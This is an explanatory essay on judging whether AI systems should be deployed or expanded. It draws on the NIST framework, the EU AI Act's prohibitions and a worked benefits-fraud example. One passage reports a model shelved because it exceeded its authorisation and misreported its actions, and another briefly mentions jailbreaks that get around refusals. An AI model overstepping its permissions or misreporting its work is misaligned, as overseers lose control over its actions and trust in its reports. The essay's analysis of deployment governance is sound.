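# Deciding whether an AI system should be deployed or expanded, beyond whether it works

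## Whether a system works and whether it should be used

An organisation that builds or buys an artificial intelligence (AI) system has to decide whether to deploy it. This involves judging whether the system can do the task (capability) and whether it should be allowed to do it for particular people, with a particular level of access and supervision (permission). Tests can largely establish capability. Permission also depends on who is harmed when the system errs, what the law allows, and what the organisation could do instead.

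An AI laboratory such as OpenAI faces this decision before releasing a new model to the public, and a hospital faces it when a vendor offers software that reads scans. The decision recurs because organisations rarely leave a useful system unchanged. They add users, connect it to more databases, or stop checking its work.

### The basic terms

*Capability* means what a system can do under given conditions, as measured by tests or use. The conditions matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of general-purpose AI guided by more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap": scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world.

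A use of an AI system is *permissible* if people ought to allow it, all relevant reasons considered. Using a model to draft letters may be permissible even if using the same model to decide who gets a pension is not.

A *developer* is the organisation that builds a model, and a *deployer* is the organisation that puts a system to use. A model is the trained program, and a system is the model plus whatever surrounds it, such as a chat window, a content filter or a link to a database. One organisation can be both developer and deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the legal definitions in the European Union's AI Act, defines a "provider" as a body that develops a system, or has it developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A public agency that commissions a model and runs it under its own name is therefore both a provider and a deployer.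 More often, the developer and deployer are separate organisations, and then the developer knows how the model behaved in testing while the deployer knows the people it will affect.

*Deployment* means putting a system to practical use, inside or outside the organisation. A laboratory whose engineers write code with an unreleased model has already deployed that model internally.

People in the field use "scaling" in two senses. *Expansion* means giving a deployed system more users, more uses, more access or more freedom to act. *Training scale-up* means training a larger or more capable model, usually with more data and computing power. A benefits office can extend an old model to a new class of claimants without any new training, and a laboratory can train a much larger model without deploying it. Approving one kind of scaling therefore doesn't settle whether to approve the other.

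### How NIST separates the two questions

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, published in January 2023 by the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats whether an AI system works and whether it should be used as separate questions. The framework is voluntary and groups organisations' work into four functions: Govern (policies and responsibilities), Map (context, purposes and likely effects), Measure (testing) and Manage (acting on the results).

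Under MANAGE 1.1 in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), an organisation determines whether a system achieves its intended purposes and stated objectives, and also "whether its development or deployment should proceed". The second determination would be unnecessary if achieving the purpose were enough. *Manage*, a page of the framework's companion Playbook, explains that AI "may not necessarily be the right solution" to a given problem, so an organisation should formally weigh a system's risks against its benefits.

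The same separation appears in the testing items. Under MEASURE 2.5, the organisation demonstrates that the system is valid and reliable. Under MEASURE 2.6, it demonstrates that the system is safe and that the *residual risk* (the risk left after safeguards) stays within the organisation's *risk tolerance* (the most risk it has said it will accept). A valid and reliable system can still fail 2.6. NIST also expects organisations to consider non-AI alternatives, and testing the system alone can't provide that comparison.

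NIST places an initial "go/no-go decision" after the Map function, when the organisation understands the setting but may not yet have built anything. The question of whether a system should be used can therefore come up before there is one to test, and an organisation may be able to refuse at that point after only a few meetings.

NIST wants the decision to rest on an assessment of risks, impacts, costs and benefits in context, with input from a broad set of interested parties. Its framework gives no formula for combining these factors, and each organisation sets its own risk tolerance. NIST is revising the framework, so the item numbers may change.

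### A benefits agency and its fraud model

Suppose a benefits agency pays 100,000 claims a year, of which 2,000 are fraudulent, and its investigators have time to examine 5,000. They currently choose claims at random, so they catch about 100 frauds and investigate about 4,900 honest claimants. A vendor offers a model that scores every claim for risk of fraud. If the investigators examine the 5,000 claims with the highest scores instead, they will catch 1,000 frauds and investigate 4,000 honest claimants.

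By these numbers, the model works. With the same staff, the agency finds ten times as much fraud and bothers 900 fewer honest people. That is a serious reason to deploy it, which a cautious official might overlook. Still, four in five flagged claimants have done nothing wrong, and the effect on them depends on how the agency responds to a flag. If a caseworker checks the documents while payments continue, an honest claimant loses perhaps an hour. If the agency stops payments until the claimant has cleared things up, 4,000 honest households a year go without income because of a score. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but its accuracy makes suspension look reasonable, since nobody would suspend payments to claimants picked at random.

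The agency could end up in any of four positions:

| | Permissible | Not permissible |
|---|---|---|
| **Works** | The model ranks claims for a caseworker; payments continue and claimants can appeal | The same model's flags stop payments automatically |
| **Fails** | The agency tries a poor model on closed cases and nobody acts on the results | The agency investigates and penalises people on flags no better than chance |

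A system that fails can still have a permissible use, because agencies find out that a system fails by testing it. If this agency may lawfully use its closed files for testing, it does nothing wrong by running the model on them and finding that the scores are worthless. Permission to run that test does not include permission to use the model on live claims.

The case that needs the most explaining is a system that works but that nobody should use. Automatic suspension could make a system unacceptable in this way, and so could accuracy that depends on medical records claimants handed over for a different purpose. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make a much broader objection in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They hold that it is illegitimate by default to make decisions about individuals with algorithms built to maximise predictive accuracy, unless the developer can justify how a given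 application avoids a set of recurring flaws. Their argument would apply to the agency's model if it predicted which claimants would cheat next year, and the vendor would have to provide the justification. But their objection is partly about whether such systems work, since they also think the flaws cancel out the promised benefits.

### When a system fails

If a system does not work, that is usually reason enough not to use it. Raji, Kumar and colleagues argued in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that much of the debate about AI ethics overlooks this, because both critics and promoters assume that the products work. They searched a database of more than 800 incidents and picked out 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which the reported harm came from a failure of the technology. Some of the systems attempted impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a face. Others were badly engineered,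 failed in conditions their designers had not foreseen, or were sold on false claims.

Raji and colleagues write that people can weigh the benefits and drawbacks of a product that works, but that the decision is "a much simpler calculation" when it doesn't, since there is little or no benefit to weigh. One of their cases closely resembles the invented agency. Michigan's MiDAS system falsely flagged over 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. Brian Russell, one of the people accused, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. People can reject that system without a theory of just welfare administration. Raji and colleagues add that malfunction is often easier to measure than injustice, and that consumer protection and warranty law in the United States already offer remedies for products that do not do what the seller promised.

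All of this assumes some agreement on what "works" means, and Raji and colleagues concede that they have no perfect definition. Defining it as fitness for the intended use is incomplete because some intended uses are impossible. Defining it as living up to the vendor's claims is also incomplete, because the vendor may have promised the wrong thing. Defining it as meeting the expectations of everyone concerned is too broad because it mixes ethical objections with performance. The AI Act uses a definition close to fitness for use. The European Commission's text defines "performance" as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which is stated in the provider's own documents.

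That definition could mislead the benefits agency. Suppose the vendor trained the model on past fraud findings. Those records contain only the frauds that investigators caught, which depends on where they looked. If they spent years concentrating on one district, the model may learn to flag that district. It could then score very well on more records of the same kind while telling the agency little about fraud. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, treat such problems as questions of validity, the social science term for whether a measure captures what it is supposed to. They want organisations to ask about validity while deciding whether to build the tool at all. The random investigations in the example help here because they show how much fraud there is in places where nobody suspected any.

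Sometimes an organisation acts before anyone knows whether the system works. Raji and colleagues describe how the Educational Testing Service, whose English exams foreign students in Britain were taking, used voice recognition to find people who had sent someone else to sit the test. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid. The Home Office began cancelling visas, although it lacked the expertise to check the results and did not yet have an expert opinion on them. Experts later disagreed about the error rate, with estimates from 1% to 30%. If those rates apply to the tests classed as invalid, between about 340 and 10,000 results were wrong. A department that cannot narrow that range has a good reason not to cancel visas, whatever the true figure is.

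### When a system succeeds

Showing that an AI system works answers one objection to using it but leaves others, and greater capability can add more. In 2022 Raji and colleagues called worries about humans losing control of highly intelligent systems extremely premature, because those worries assume that the industry's systems reliably do what it asks. That was fair for the fraud detectors and face recognition products in their sample, but it is out of date for general-purpose models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released new models with additional safeguards after they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This concern arises because the models may be competent enough to give accurate laboratory instructions.

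Risk depends on both the probability of a harm and its severity. A more capable system may make fewer mistakes, but its owners then tend to trust it with more, so each remaining mistake does more damage. At the benefits agency, the scoring model wrongly flags 4 claims in every 100, and each wrong flag takes up an hour of an honest claimant's time, worth say £15, so the harm averages 60p per claim. The vendor now offers an *agent*, an AI system that takes actions by itself, to open cases, write to claimants and suspend payments. It wrongly accuses only 4 claimants in every 1,000, but each of them loses a £600 payment. The harm per claim rises to £2.40, four times as much, even though the agent makes a tenth as many errors. Misuse gets worse in the same way, since an intruder who takes over the agent can cut off people's money rather than just tamper with scores.

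Greater capability is not in general a reason to reject a system. The agent might save the agency far more in staff time and stopped fraud than the extra £180,000 a year of harm to claimants, and refusing it would lose that saving. A better system can also be safer at the same job. If the vendor used the improved accuracy only to rank claims for caseworkers, harm to honest claimants would fall. The case for deployment weakens when a system's added power to do damage outweighs its added benefit and the safeguards, which cannot be judged from an accuracy figure alone.

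It is safer to say that a system "works" only if it does its stated task. On a broader definition, a system that oversteps its instructions does not work, so every question of permission becomes a question of capability. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) describes such a system, which OpenAI built for more complex tasks with less human help, then shelved because it exceeded its authorisation and misreported its actions. The choice of definition is partly a matter of words, but if "works" covers everything that anyone could reasonably want from a system, the engineers who certify that it works have also decided, probably without noticing, that people should use it. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction between capabilities, which are what a system can do, and alignment, which is its propensity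 to use those capabilities as people intend.

### Legality, and refusals by the model

Legal permission is one part of permissibility. The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain AI practices and sets requirements for high-risk systems. An organisation that means to obey the law must rule out prohibited uses, but it still has to judge the uses that the law allows. The benefits agency's lawyers might confirm that it may suspend payments on the basis of a flag, and its director might still refuse because the appeals office takes three months and rent is due every four weeks. NIST lists legal requirements separately, under GOVERN 1.1, so an organisation that has met them still has to decide under MANAGE 1.1 whether deployment should proceed.

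Permissibility is also easy to confuse with a model's refusals. Developers train many chat models to decline certain requests, such as requests for instructions to make a weapon. Such a refusal is a *safeguard*, a measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm, and it applies to one request at a time. Users can sometimes get around it with a *jailbreak*, a prompt written to defeat such protections. Reliable refusals strengthen the case for releasing a model, but people still have to decide whether to release it, to whom and with what access. Many systems never refuse requests. The agency's scoring model will score any claim it is given, for any purpose, so someone at the agency has to stop improper uses.

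## Reasons to refuse a system that works

An organisation that turns down a working system needs a reason other than performance. Philosophers, lawyers and officials have offered at least six, and it matters which one an organisation relies on, because they would be resolved in different ways. The benefits agency could meet some objections to its fraud model by hiring appeals staff, but others would remain even if the model never made a mistake.

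### Tasks that belong to people

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. It understood nothing, yet people confided in it, and some psychiatrists hoped that similar programs would one day treat hundreds of patients. This appalled Weizenbaum, who argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people should not give computers certain tasks, including judging and psychiatry, even if computers can do them. He accepted that a computer might sometimes reach the correct decision, but thought it would do so on a basis that no human being should accept.

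Weizenbaum gave two arguments for this, and only the first depends on the state of the technology. The first was that nobody knew how to make computers wise, so nobody should give them tasks that demand wisdom. The second was based on what people owe each other. He objected to putting computers in human roles that involve respect, understanding or love. If a patient needs another person to understand her, a program with better answers still doesn't meet that need.

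Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, defend something close to the argument from wisdom. They hold that experienced people notice morally important features of a situation that nobody can write down as rules. A military targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target but miss whatever makes it doubtful that anyone should shoot. They add that if such sensitivity could be codified, engineers would probably have coded it already. This last step is weak because engineers now build systems that learn from examples what no one can state as a rule. Wood and Rebera want people of good character and judgement to operate these systems, and do not conclude that armies should refuse them.

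The best reply to Weizenbaum is that patients can choose. Someone who cannot find a therapist, or who would rather tell a machine something shameful, may do better with a program than with nothing. If she knows she is talking to a program, it is hard to see why a clinic should refuse her. A defendant cannot choose who sentences him, so Weizenbaum's objection is much stronger for courts than for voluntary therapy, although he applied it to both.

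### Accurate predictions and unjust decisions

Wang and colleagues' presumption against predictive decision-making covers software such as the tools judges use to decide on release before trial and the tools child protection agencies use to choose which families to investigate. Some of the seven flaws they find in such systems are failures of prediction. For example, the training data may come from a different population, and people's lives are hard to predict by any method. But other flaws remain even when the predictions are accurate. A judge who knows that a defendant will probably miss a court date still does not know whether jail or a text message reminder would be the better response. Institutions also tend to predict what they have data on, which may not be what they care about.

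American health insurers and hospitals made that last mistake with software that picked patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's costs reasonably well, but the resulting decisions were unjust. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in *Science* in 2019 that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. They estimated that removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

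A better choice of target can repair that kind of injustice, but the kind addressed in Recital 42 of the European Union's AI Act is harder to repair. The recital, which gives reasons for the Act's rules, states that the presumption of innocence requires authorities to judge people on what they have actually done, never on behaviour that an AI system predicts solely from traits such as nationality, debts, number of children or type of car. Suppose that 30 in 100 people with a given profile will commit a crime, exactly as a model predicts. Even though the model's estimate is exact, detaining all 100 would punish 70 people who will never offend and 30 who have not offended yet.

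The objection is much weaker when the decision is whether to offer something. A school wrongs no one by giving a pupil reading lessons she turns out not to need, unless another child loses a place as a result. Officials also make predictions whenever they grant bail or open an investigation, so refusing the software does not remove prediction from the decision.

### Risks to people who did not agree

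The benefits agency's agent suspends payments by itself, and its mistakes cost 400 honest claimants a total of £240,000 a year. If it also saves the agency £1 million a year, the net gain is £760,000. Under a cost-benefit analysis, which multiplies each possible gain and loss by its probability and adds up the results for everyone, the agency should therefore use the agent, even though the 400 claimants receive none of that gain.

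The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has made this the centre of his work on risk, including *The Ethics of Risk* (2013). He objects that adding up gains and losses lets a benefit to one person offset a danger to another, as if they were the same person. He starts from the presumption that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. Taken literally, that would forbid driving, so he lets the presumption give way when the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers endanger each other, but each benefits from having roads. In Hansson's analysis, the people in the worst position are those who bear a risk without benefiting from it or having a say in it.

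Honest claimants gain a little from a scheme that loses less money to fraud. The agency could make the exchange fairer by restoring wrongly stopped payments within days and compensating people for the interruption. Consent is harder to get when a developer releases a model that might help a stranger make a biological weapon, because the people at risk include many who have never used the model, and no developer can ask them all. Hansson's test can still apply, since it depends on whether the arrangement is fair to the people at risk and works to their advantage.

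Defenders of cost-benefit analysis answer that society makes thousands of such decisions. They argue that if it always picks the option with the largest net gain, losses in one case are offset by gains in others, and nearly everyone ends up better off. That works only if the losses fall on different people each time. Poor households face automated checks on their benefits, credit and tenancies, so they may lose repeatedly. Hansson's test also has a gap, because it doesn't define how widely to draw the "system". Almost any risk passes if the system is the whole economy, but very few pass if it is a single deployment. An organisation that uses the test therefore has to say which system it means.

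### Reasons, appeals and someone to hold responsible

When an official stops someone's payments, that person can normally ask why, dispute the answer and complain about the official. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) points out that American legal standards on delegation, reason-giving and judicial review remain tied to human officials, while agencies increasingly rely on AI to interpret and carry out policy. A caseworker who knows only that a claimant scored 0.87 cannot give a reason the claimant could dispute.

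Wood and Rebera distinguish systems that nobody could understand from systems that people could understand in principle but not in practice, because they are too large or because their makers retrain them before anyone finishes reviewing the last version. The difference means little to someone accused of fraud, who gets no explanation in either case. Adding a human reviewer does not necessarily help, because the reviewer may not understand the system, may have too little time to intervene, or may defer to whatever it recommends.

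One of their examples shows how much the harm from a model's error can depend on how the model is used. A security service uses software to spot threats, and the software flags someone who is unarmed. If a guard has to check the video before anyone acts, the guard sees that there is no weapon and the error does no harm. If the same software controls a weapon that is out of radio contact, the weapon may fire and nobody can stop it.

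One reply is that an appeal doesn't require anyone to explain the inside of the model. People are opaque too, and a caseworker may sincerely give a reason that wasn't the real one. The claimant needs to see the evidence, answer it, and have someone with the power to overrule the score look at the case afresh. An organisation that can provide this has largely met the objection, but it costs money. At half a day each, proper hearings for all 4,000 honest claimants whom the scoring model flags would take 2,000 working days a year. Wang and colleagues include this among the seven flaws they list, because real opportunities to contest decisions use up much of the saving that made automation attractive.

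### Institutions that are not ready

A system can be good enough while the organisation that wants it is not. Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, describe two such cases from a large public school system. The three researchers, who work at the Philippine Department of Education, propose that an institution check five things before it expands a system:

- whether it has a route to approval and the system fits the staff's daily work;
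- whether it can get representative data;
- whether it has qualified people to review the outputs and act on them;
- whether it has money after the pilot ends;
- whether it has a legal basis, including consent and a way to appeal.

One of the two systems estimates young children's body measurements from ordinary photographs, so that schools can refer children who may need help. The team collected data and built an early model within two months. Extending the data collection to more schools took over six more months, because the team had to negotiate approvals and access at each site, and the school calendar limited when anyone could act. Schools have used the system at about a dozen sites. Before expanding it further, the institution needs data from more varied places, qualified people to whom schools can refer children, and legal arrangements for sharing health-related records between units.

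The other system analyses children's reading aloud for early signs of learning difficulties. It grew out of an earlier project that the team dropped because the data did not exist. Internal reviewers have kept it in a limited pilot. For wider use, they required limits on who could see a child's risk score, checks against the existing screening method, rules to stop the score becoming a stigmatising label, and a plan for keeping the project going when the leadership changes.

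A better model would not have removed most of these obstacles. A child whom the software correctly identifies gains nothing if no specialist is available to see her. But Legara and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call the bottlenecks institutional rather than technical, because the photograph system's narrow training data leaves open whether it works on children in other regions. They acknowledge that two cases from one country do not validate anything in general, and neither case shows that holding back prevented a harm, since nobody tried the alternative. They also claim that each of the five conditions is independently necessary, but accept that some shortfalls justify a smaller pilot rather than a stop.

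If unreadiness is a reason to wait, an institution could wait forever. Poor public services rarely have spare specialists or guaranteed budgets, so a strict readiness test could deny new tools to the places that need them most. An institution that refuses a system on this ground should therefore state what is missing and what it would take to supply it.

### One system deciding for everyone

Suppose ten employers each use a hiring tool that wrongly rejects one suitable applicant in five. If they use different tools whose errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same suitable applicant is about one in ten million. If they all use the same tool and give it the same application, one suitable applicant in five is rejected by all ten. Each employer's error rate is still one in five, so none of them would discover the problem by testing its own tool.

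Creel and Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary rejection by one employer usually wrongs nobody, but the same arbitrariness across a whole sector shuts people out of opportunities without adequate justification. The effects of surveillance also change with scale. A network that recognises every face on every street might threaten people's freedom to attend a protest, even though a single police officer recognising a face in the street does not.

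Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues add that the law handles this kind of harm badly. Data protection law treats harms as violations of one person's rights, with a remedy for that person, and leaves little room to challenge how a system reorganises a whole area of life.

However, people often want consistency from public bodies. If a hundred caseworkers each apply their own standard, claimants with the same facts get different answers, and no single correction fixes the problem for all of them. An error in a shared system affects everyone, but its owner can also fix it for everyone at once. Human decisions are not independent either, since recruiters share prejudices. The objection to a shared system is strongest when people have no alternative, and the ten employers could weaken it by keeping another route to a job, such as an interview for some applicants whom the tool rejects.

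### What Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the uses of AI that the European Union bans. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), these practices violate fundamental rights and EU values "by their inherent nature". *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (García Majado, 2025) similarly describes them as impossible to use without putting those rights and values at risk.

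The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) summarise the eight original entries, which have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and added two more. These took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms. The last column below is an interpretation, although the recitals support several of its entries.

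| Prohibited use | Main exception or limit | Reasons it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people in ways that distort their behaviour | Applies only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely | Risk without agreement |
| Exploiting age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort behaviour | The same harm test | Risk without agreement; injustice |
| Social scoring | Applies only if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate, or that draws on data from unrelated settings | Injustice; one system reaching into every part of life |
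| Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Support for a human assessment of objective facts linked to a crime | Injustice; nobody to answer for the judgement |
| Building face recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping of the internet or CCTV | None listed | No agreement; scale |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons | Unequal power; doubtful science |
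| Inferring race, politics, union membership, religion or sexuality from biometric data | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data | Injustice |
| Real-time face recognition and similar identification in public places for law enforcement | Searches for certain victims, threats and suspects | Scale; no agreement |
| Making realistic intimate or sexual images of an identifiable person | That person's explicit consent | Harm without agreement |
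| Making child sexual abuse material | Lawful work such as criminal investigation or safety testing | Harm to people who cannot agree |

Unlike the other bans, the ban on inferring emotions rests partly on the claim that the technology doesn't work. Recital 44 cites limited reliability and large differences in how people express emotion. A reliable emotion detector would remove that objection, but not the recital's other concern about the imbalance of power between employers and workers or between schools and pupils.

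No entry follows Weizenbaum in forbidding a task simply because a machine would do it, and none depends on whether the deployer is ready. Both concerns appear only in the exceptions, such as the one that exempts a crime prediction from the ban because of human assessment. At the benefits agency, a model that predicted criminal fraud solely from claimants' nationality and debts could fall under that ban. A model that pointed caseworkers to contradictions in a claimant's documents would be much less likely to.

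William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that, under the two new bans, a provider breaks the law by marketing a system intended to make such images. A provider also breaks the law by marketing a general image generator that will foreseeably and repeatably make them without significant modification, if the generator lacks adequate measures to prevent this. Whether the same underlying model is lawful can therefore depend on its filters. Deployers break the law only if they use a system for the forbidden purpose, so a design studio may keep using a poorly safeguarded generator to draw furniture.

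Breaches can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). About a year after the first bans took effect, however, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that nobody had announced any enforcement action. It dates the start of enforcement to 2 August 2025, whereas the European Commission's review gives 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendment postponed detailed requirements for many riskier uses that Article 5 leaves lawful, such as AI in recruitment, until 2 December 2027.

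### What refusing costs

Refusing a system that works means giving up the good it would have done. If the benefits agency rejects even the cautious version of its fraud model, in which payments continue while caseworkers check, it keeps missing frauds it could have caught and investigating honest people it could have left alone. In the school system that Legara and colleagues describe, each year of delay may leave children without referrals that the photograph tool would have prompted.

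Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recall a claim made for decades in medicine, that American drug regulation, which Congress tightened in 1962, created a "drug lag" that kept useful treatments from patients in the name of safety. They don't settle whether the claim is true. The reasoning behind it is that officials who fear blame will refuse too often, because a patient injured by a bad drug can be identified and can sue, while a patient who dies waiting for a good drug usually doesn't know it existed. Companies that sell AI face roughly the opposite pressure, since they earn nothing from a product they hold back.

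An AI system should also be compared with the people who do the job now, who may do it badly. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) studied bail decisions in New York City, where judges had to predict whether defendants would return to court. It trained a model on past cases and simulated what would have happened if the model had ranked defendants by risk. The model could have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the jail population by up to 41.9% with no more failures to appear. These results depend on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. But even if the true reduction in the jail population were half as large, a court that refused such a tool out of respect for defendants would keep many of them in jail needlessly. People can still object to jailing anyone over a prediction, but New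 York was already doing that with less accurate predictions.

Withholding a system from others also creates a problem if the organisation keeps using it. A laboratory that judges a model too dangerous for the public but lets its own engineers use it has refused only external deployment. Its staff get the faster research and new discoveries, while outsiders can neither share the benefits nor check how the laboratory uses its advantage. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues warn that concentrated algorithmic power often becomes visible to the law only after design choices have reshaped institutions, and a system that nobody outside has seen is especially easy to miss.

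This concern supports requiring the laboratory to justify its internal use separately and giving access to vetted outsiders, such as hospitals or security researchers. It is not enough to justify releasing the model to everyone, because that would spread power to criminals too. All these drawbacks arise even if no rival would deploy something similar anyway.

### Which reasons can be outweighed

An absolute reason rules out a use whatever the benefits, so an organisation can treat it as a gate. It weighs other reasons against the benefits. Police face recognition is a good case for testing whether a reason is absolute. It now works well and can find killers and missing children, but it does so by scanning everyone who walks past, and even a perfectly accurate and fair system would do the same.

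Negri, Hupont and Gomez (2024), in *Face Recognition*, offer a method for deciding when such scanning is *proportionate*, meaning that the gain justifies the intrusion. They place each proposed use on a grid. The vertical axis is the loss of privacy, which rises with the number of people scanned and the sensitivity of the place: a street scores lowest, a stadium or airport higher, and a busy station highest. The horizontal axis is the harm that the wanted person might cause. It has two levels, one for murder, kidnapping or missing persons and one for terrorism. A curve then divides the grid into uses to approve and uses to reject:

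*s*(*h*) = *w* · *hʳ* − *t*

Here *h* is the harm, *w* is the probability that the wanted person will turn up, *r* is the system's reliability from 0 to 1, and *t* is a penalty for long deployments, which rises from 0 for less than a week to 0.5 for more than a month. Each use occupies a rectangle on the grid, and the method approves it if more than half of the rectangle lies below the curve. For a short deployment of a perfectly reliable system, the method in effect approves the use if the harm multiplied by the probability of finding the person exceeds the loss of privacy.

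The answer depends heavily on how much weight privacy is given relative to security. Negri and colleagues draw the grid for three imagined societies. For a terrorist suspect who may be at a stadium, the probability at which the answer changes from no to yes works out at about 23% in the society least worried about privacy, 33% in the middle one and 60% in the strictest. They acknowledge that no study has yet measured such differences. They also treat other inputs loosely, calling a probability of 0.3 "moderate" in one example and "relatively high" in another. Officials who use the formula have to state their assumptions, which is useful, but they still have to decide for themselves how much a crowd's privacy is worth.

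To judge whether scanning a crowd is proportionate, officials would need to know what the people on the police's list had done. In Stratford in June 2018, London's Metropolitan Police ran a trial that scanned about 10,000 people in six hours against a list of 486. The system raised five alerts, and officers stopped one person and arrested nobody. In a second trial, in Romford in February 2019, they scanned 10,100 people against a list of 1,996, which included people wanted for violent offences. They made arrests on three occasions, or roughly one for every 3,400 people scanned, but the police report did not give the level of harm.

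Negri and colleagues also rule out face recognition in a crowd for some crimes, whatever the probability. They leave theft and property damage off the grid because they consider them insufficient to justify it. The Danish football club Brøndby IF, for example, scans about 14,000 spectators per match for up to 100 banned fans. Its system is highly reliable, but the method does not support its use, because the club banned those fans for violent behaviour that falls short of the crimes on the grid. Article 5 would not stop the club, since its ban on real-time identification covers only law enforcement, but data protection law might.

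The AI Act similarly combines fixed limits with weighing. It bans real-time identification by the police except for three purposes: finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and locating suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Even for these purposes, the authorities must weigh the harm that would follow without the system against its effects on everyone's rights, and in principle a court or independent authority must approve the use beforehand. Each member state can decide not to allow the exceptions.

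A rule can thus be absolute for the people who apply it even though the people who wrote it weighed benefits against harms. The European Union defends its two newest bans as proportionate limits on free expression and on the freedom to run a business. Its legislators weighed these interests once, and companies may not reweigh them. A fixed rule makes sense where whoever would otherwise decide profits from approval and the harm falls on others, as with an app that undresses people in photographs. It makes less sense where the facts vary a great deal between cases, because it will then forbid some uses that would have done more good than harm. Even fixed bans require some judgment, since the European Commission's guidelines expect a case-by-case assessment of whether a given system falls under them.

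Most of the six reasons are not absolute in either sense. Imposed risk and scale are matters of degree, and Hansson himself allows the right not to be exposed to risk to be overridden. Punishing people solely for what a profile predicts comes closest to an absolute wrong, and the AI Act treats it as one when the profile predicts a crime. A missing legal basis also rules out a system, but only until someone supplies one. Legara and colleagues suggest that having too few trained operators may only limit a system to a pilot. Benefits seldom outweigh the lack of an appeal, because the agency could nearly always provide one and keep most of the benefits.

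## Defining the request and setting limits in advance

Before an organisation can judge whether a use is permissible, it has to say exactly which use it means and what it would do instead. It then has to decide how much harm it will accept, and it should do so before seeing any test results, because people who have already paid for a system are tempted to accept whatever error rate it turns out to have.

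### The scope of the request

Suppose the benefits agency's director receives a request to approve "AI for fraud detection". The phrase covers both a model that ranks claims for caseworkers and an agent that stops payments by itself. The director might reasonably approve the ranking model and refuse the agent, so the request is too broad to answer.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes that organisations evaluate the whole system as it will run, including its permissions and working conditions. A model that behaves acceptably in isolation can exceed its authority once it has tools and reads text from strangers. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) similarly defines a deployment by its model, data, available actions, human roles, technical controls and intended use. If the agency later changes any of these, it is making a different request.

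In a usable request, the agency might ask to run version 4 of the vendor's agent on new housing claims, about 100,000 a year, for twelve months. The agent may read the claim file, write to the claimant and propose a suspension, which takes effect only if a caseworker approves it. It may not open bank records, contact landlords or close a claim.

The access a system gets needs particular care. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish a system's *affordances* (the tools and resources it can use to affect the world) from its *permissions* (what it has authority to do with them). They advise organisations to ask whether the task needs each affordance, work out every action it would make possible, and then grant only the permissions the task requires. An email account that lets the agent write to claimants also lets it write to their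 employers, so the agency might restrict it to the address on the claim file. Stix and colleagues concentrate on access because researchers don't yet have a good understanding of how a model's abilities and inclinations lead to a loss of control. Limits on access can make an agent less effective, though, since one that can't open bank records will miss some frauds.

The request should also cover unintended uses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. At the agency, for example, a caseworker might use the agent to look up a former partner. The people affected include claimants' children and landlords as well as the staff who use the system. A developer of a general-purpose model has a harder task, because other companies will adapt the model and build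 it into products the developer has never seen. The developer can still say which uses it intends to allow and which misuses it has considered.

### Alternatives, including doing nothing

*To AI or Not to AI* (Srinivasan and Laird, 2025) is a guide for public agencies from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties organisation. It recommends that an agency measure how bad the problem is now and set a target before listing possible solutions, including ones without AI and leaving things as they are. For fraud, the alternatives it lists include fixed rules that flag odd claims, better software for human reviewers, public education, and security measures such as two-factor authentication.

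This comparison can greatly change the estimated benefit. The scoring model finds 1,000 frauds a year, while random checks find 100. But suppose a simple rule that flags claims sharing a bank account would find 700 with the same staff. The model's advantage then falls from 900 frauds to 300, and the agency has to decide whether 300 is worth the extra cost and risk. A caseworker can also explain the rule to a claimant in one sentence. The comparison may still favour the model if the rule mostly flags families who share an account for innocent reasons. The agency should also count the burden that random checks already place on honest claimants.

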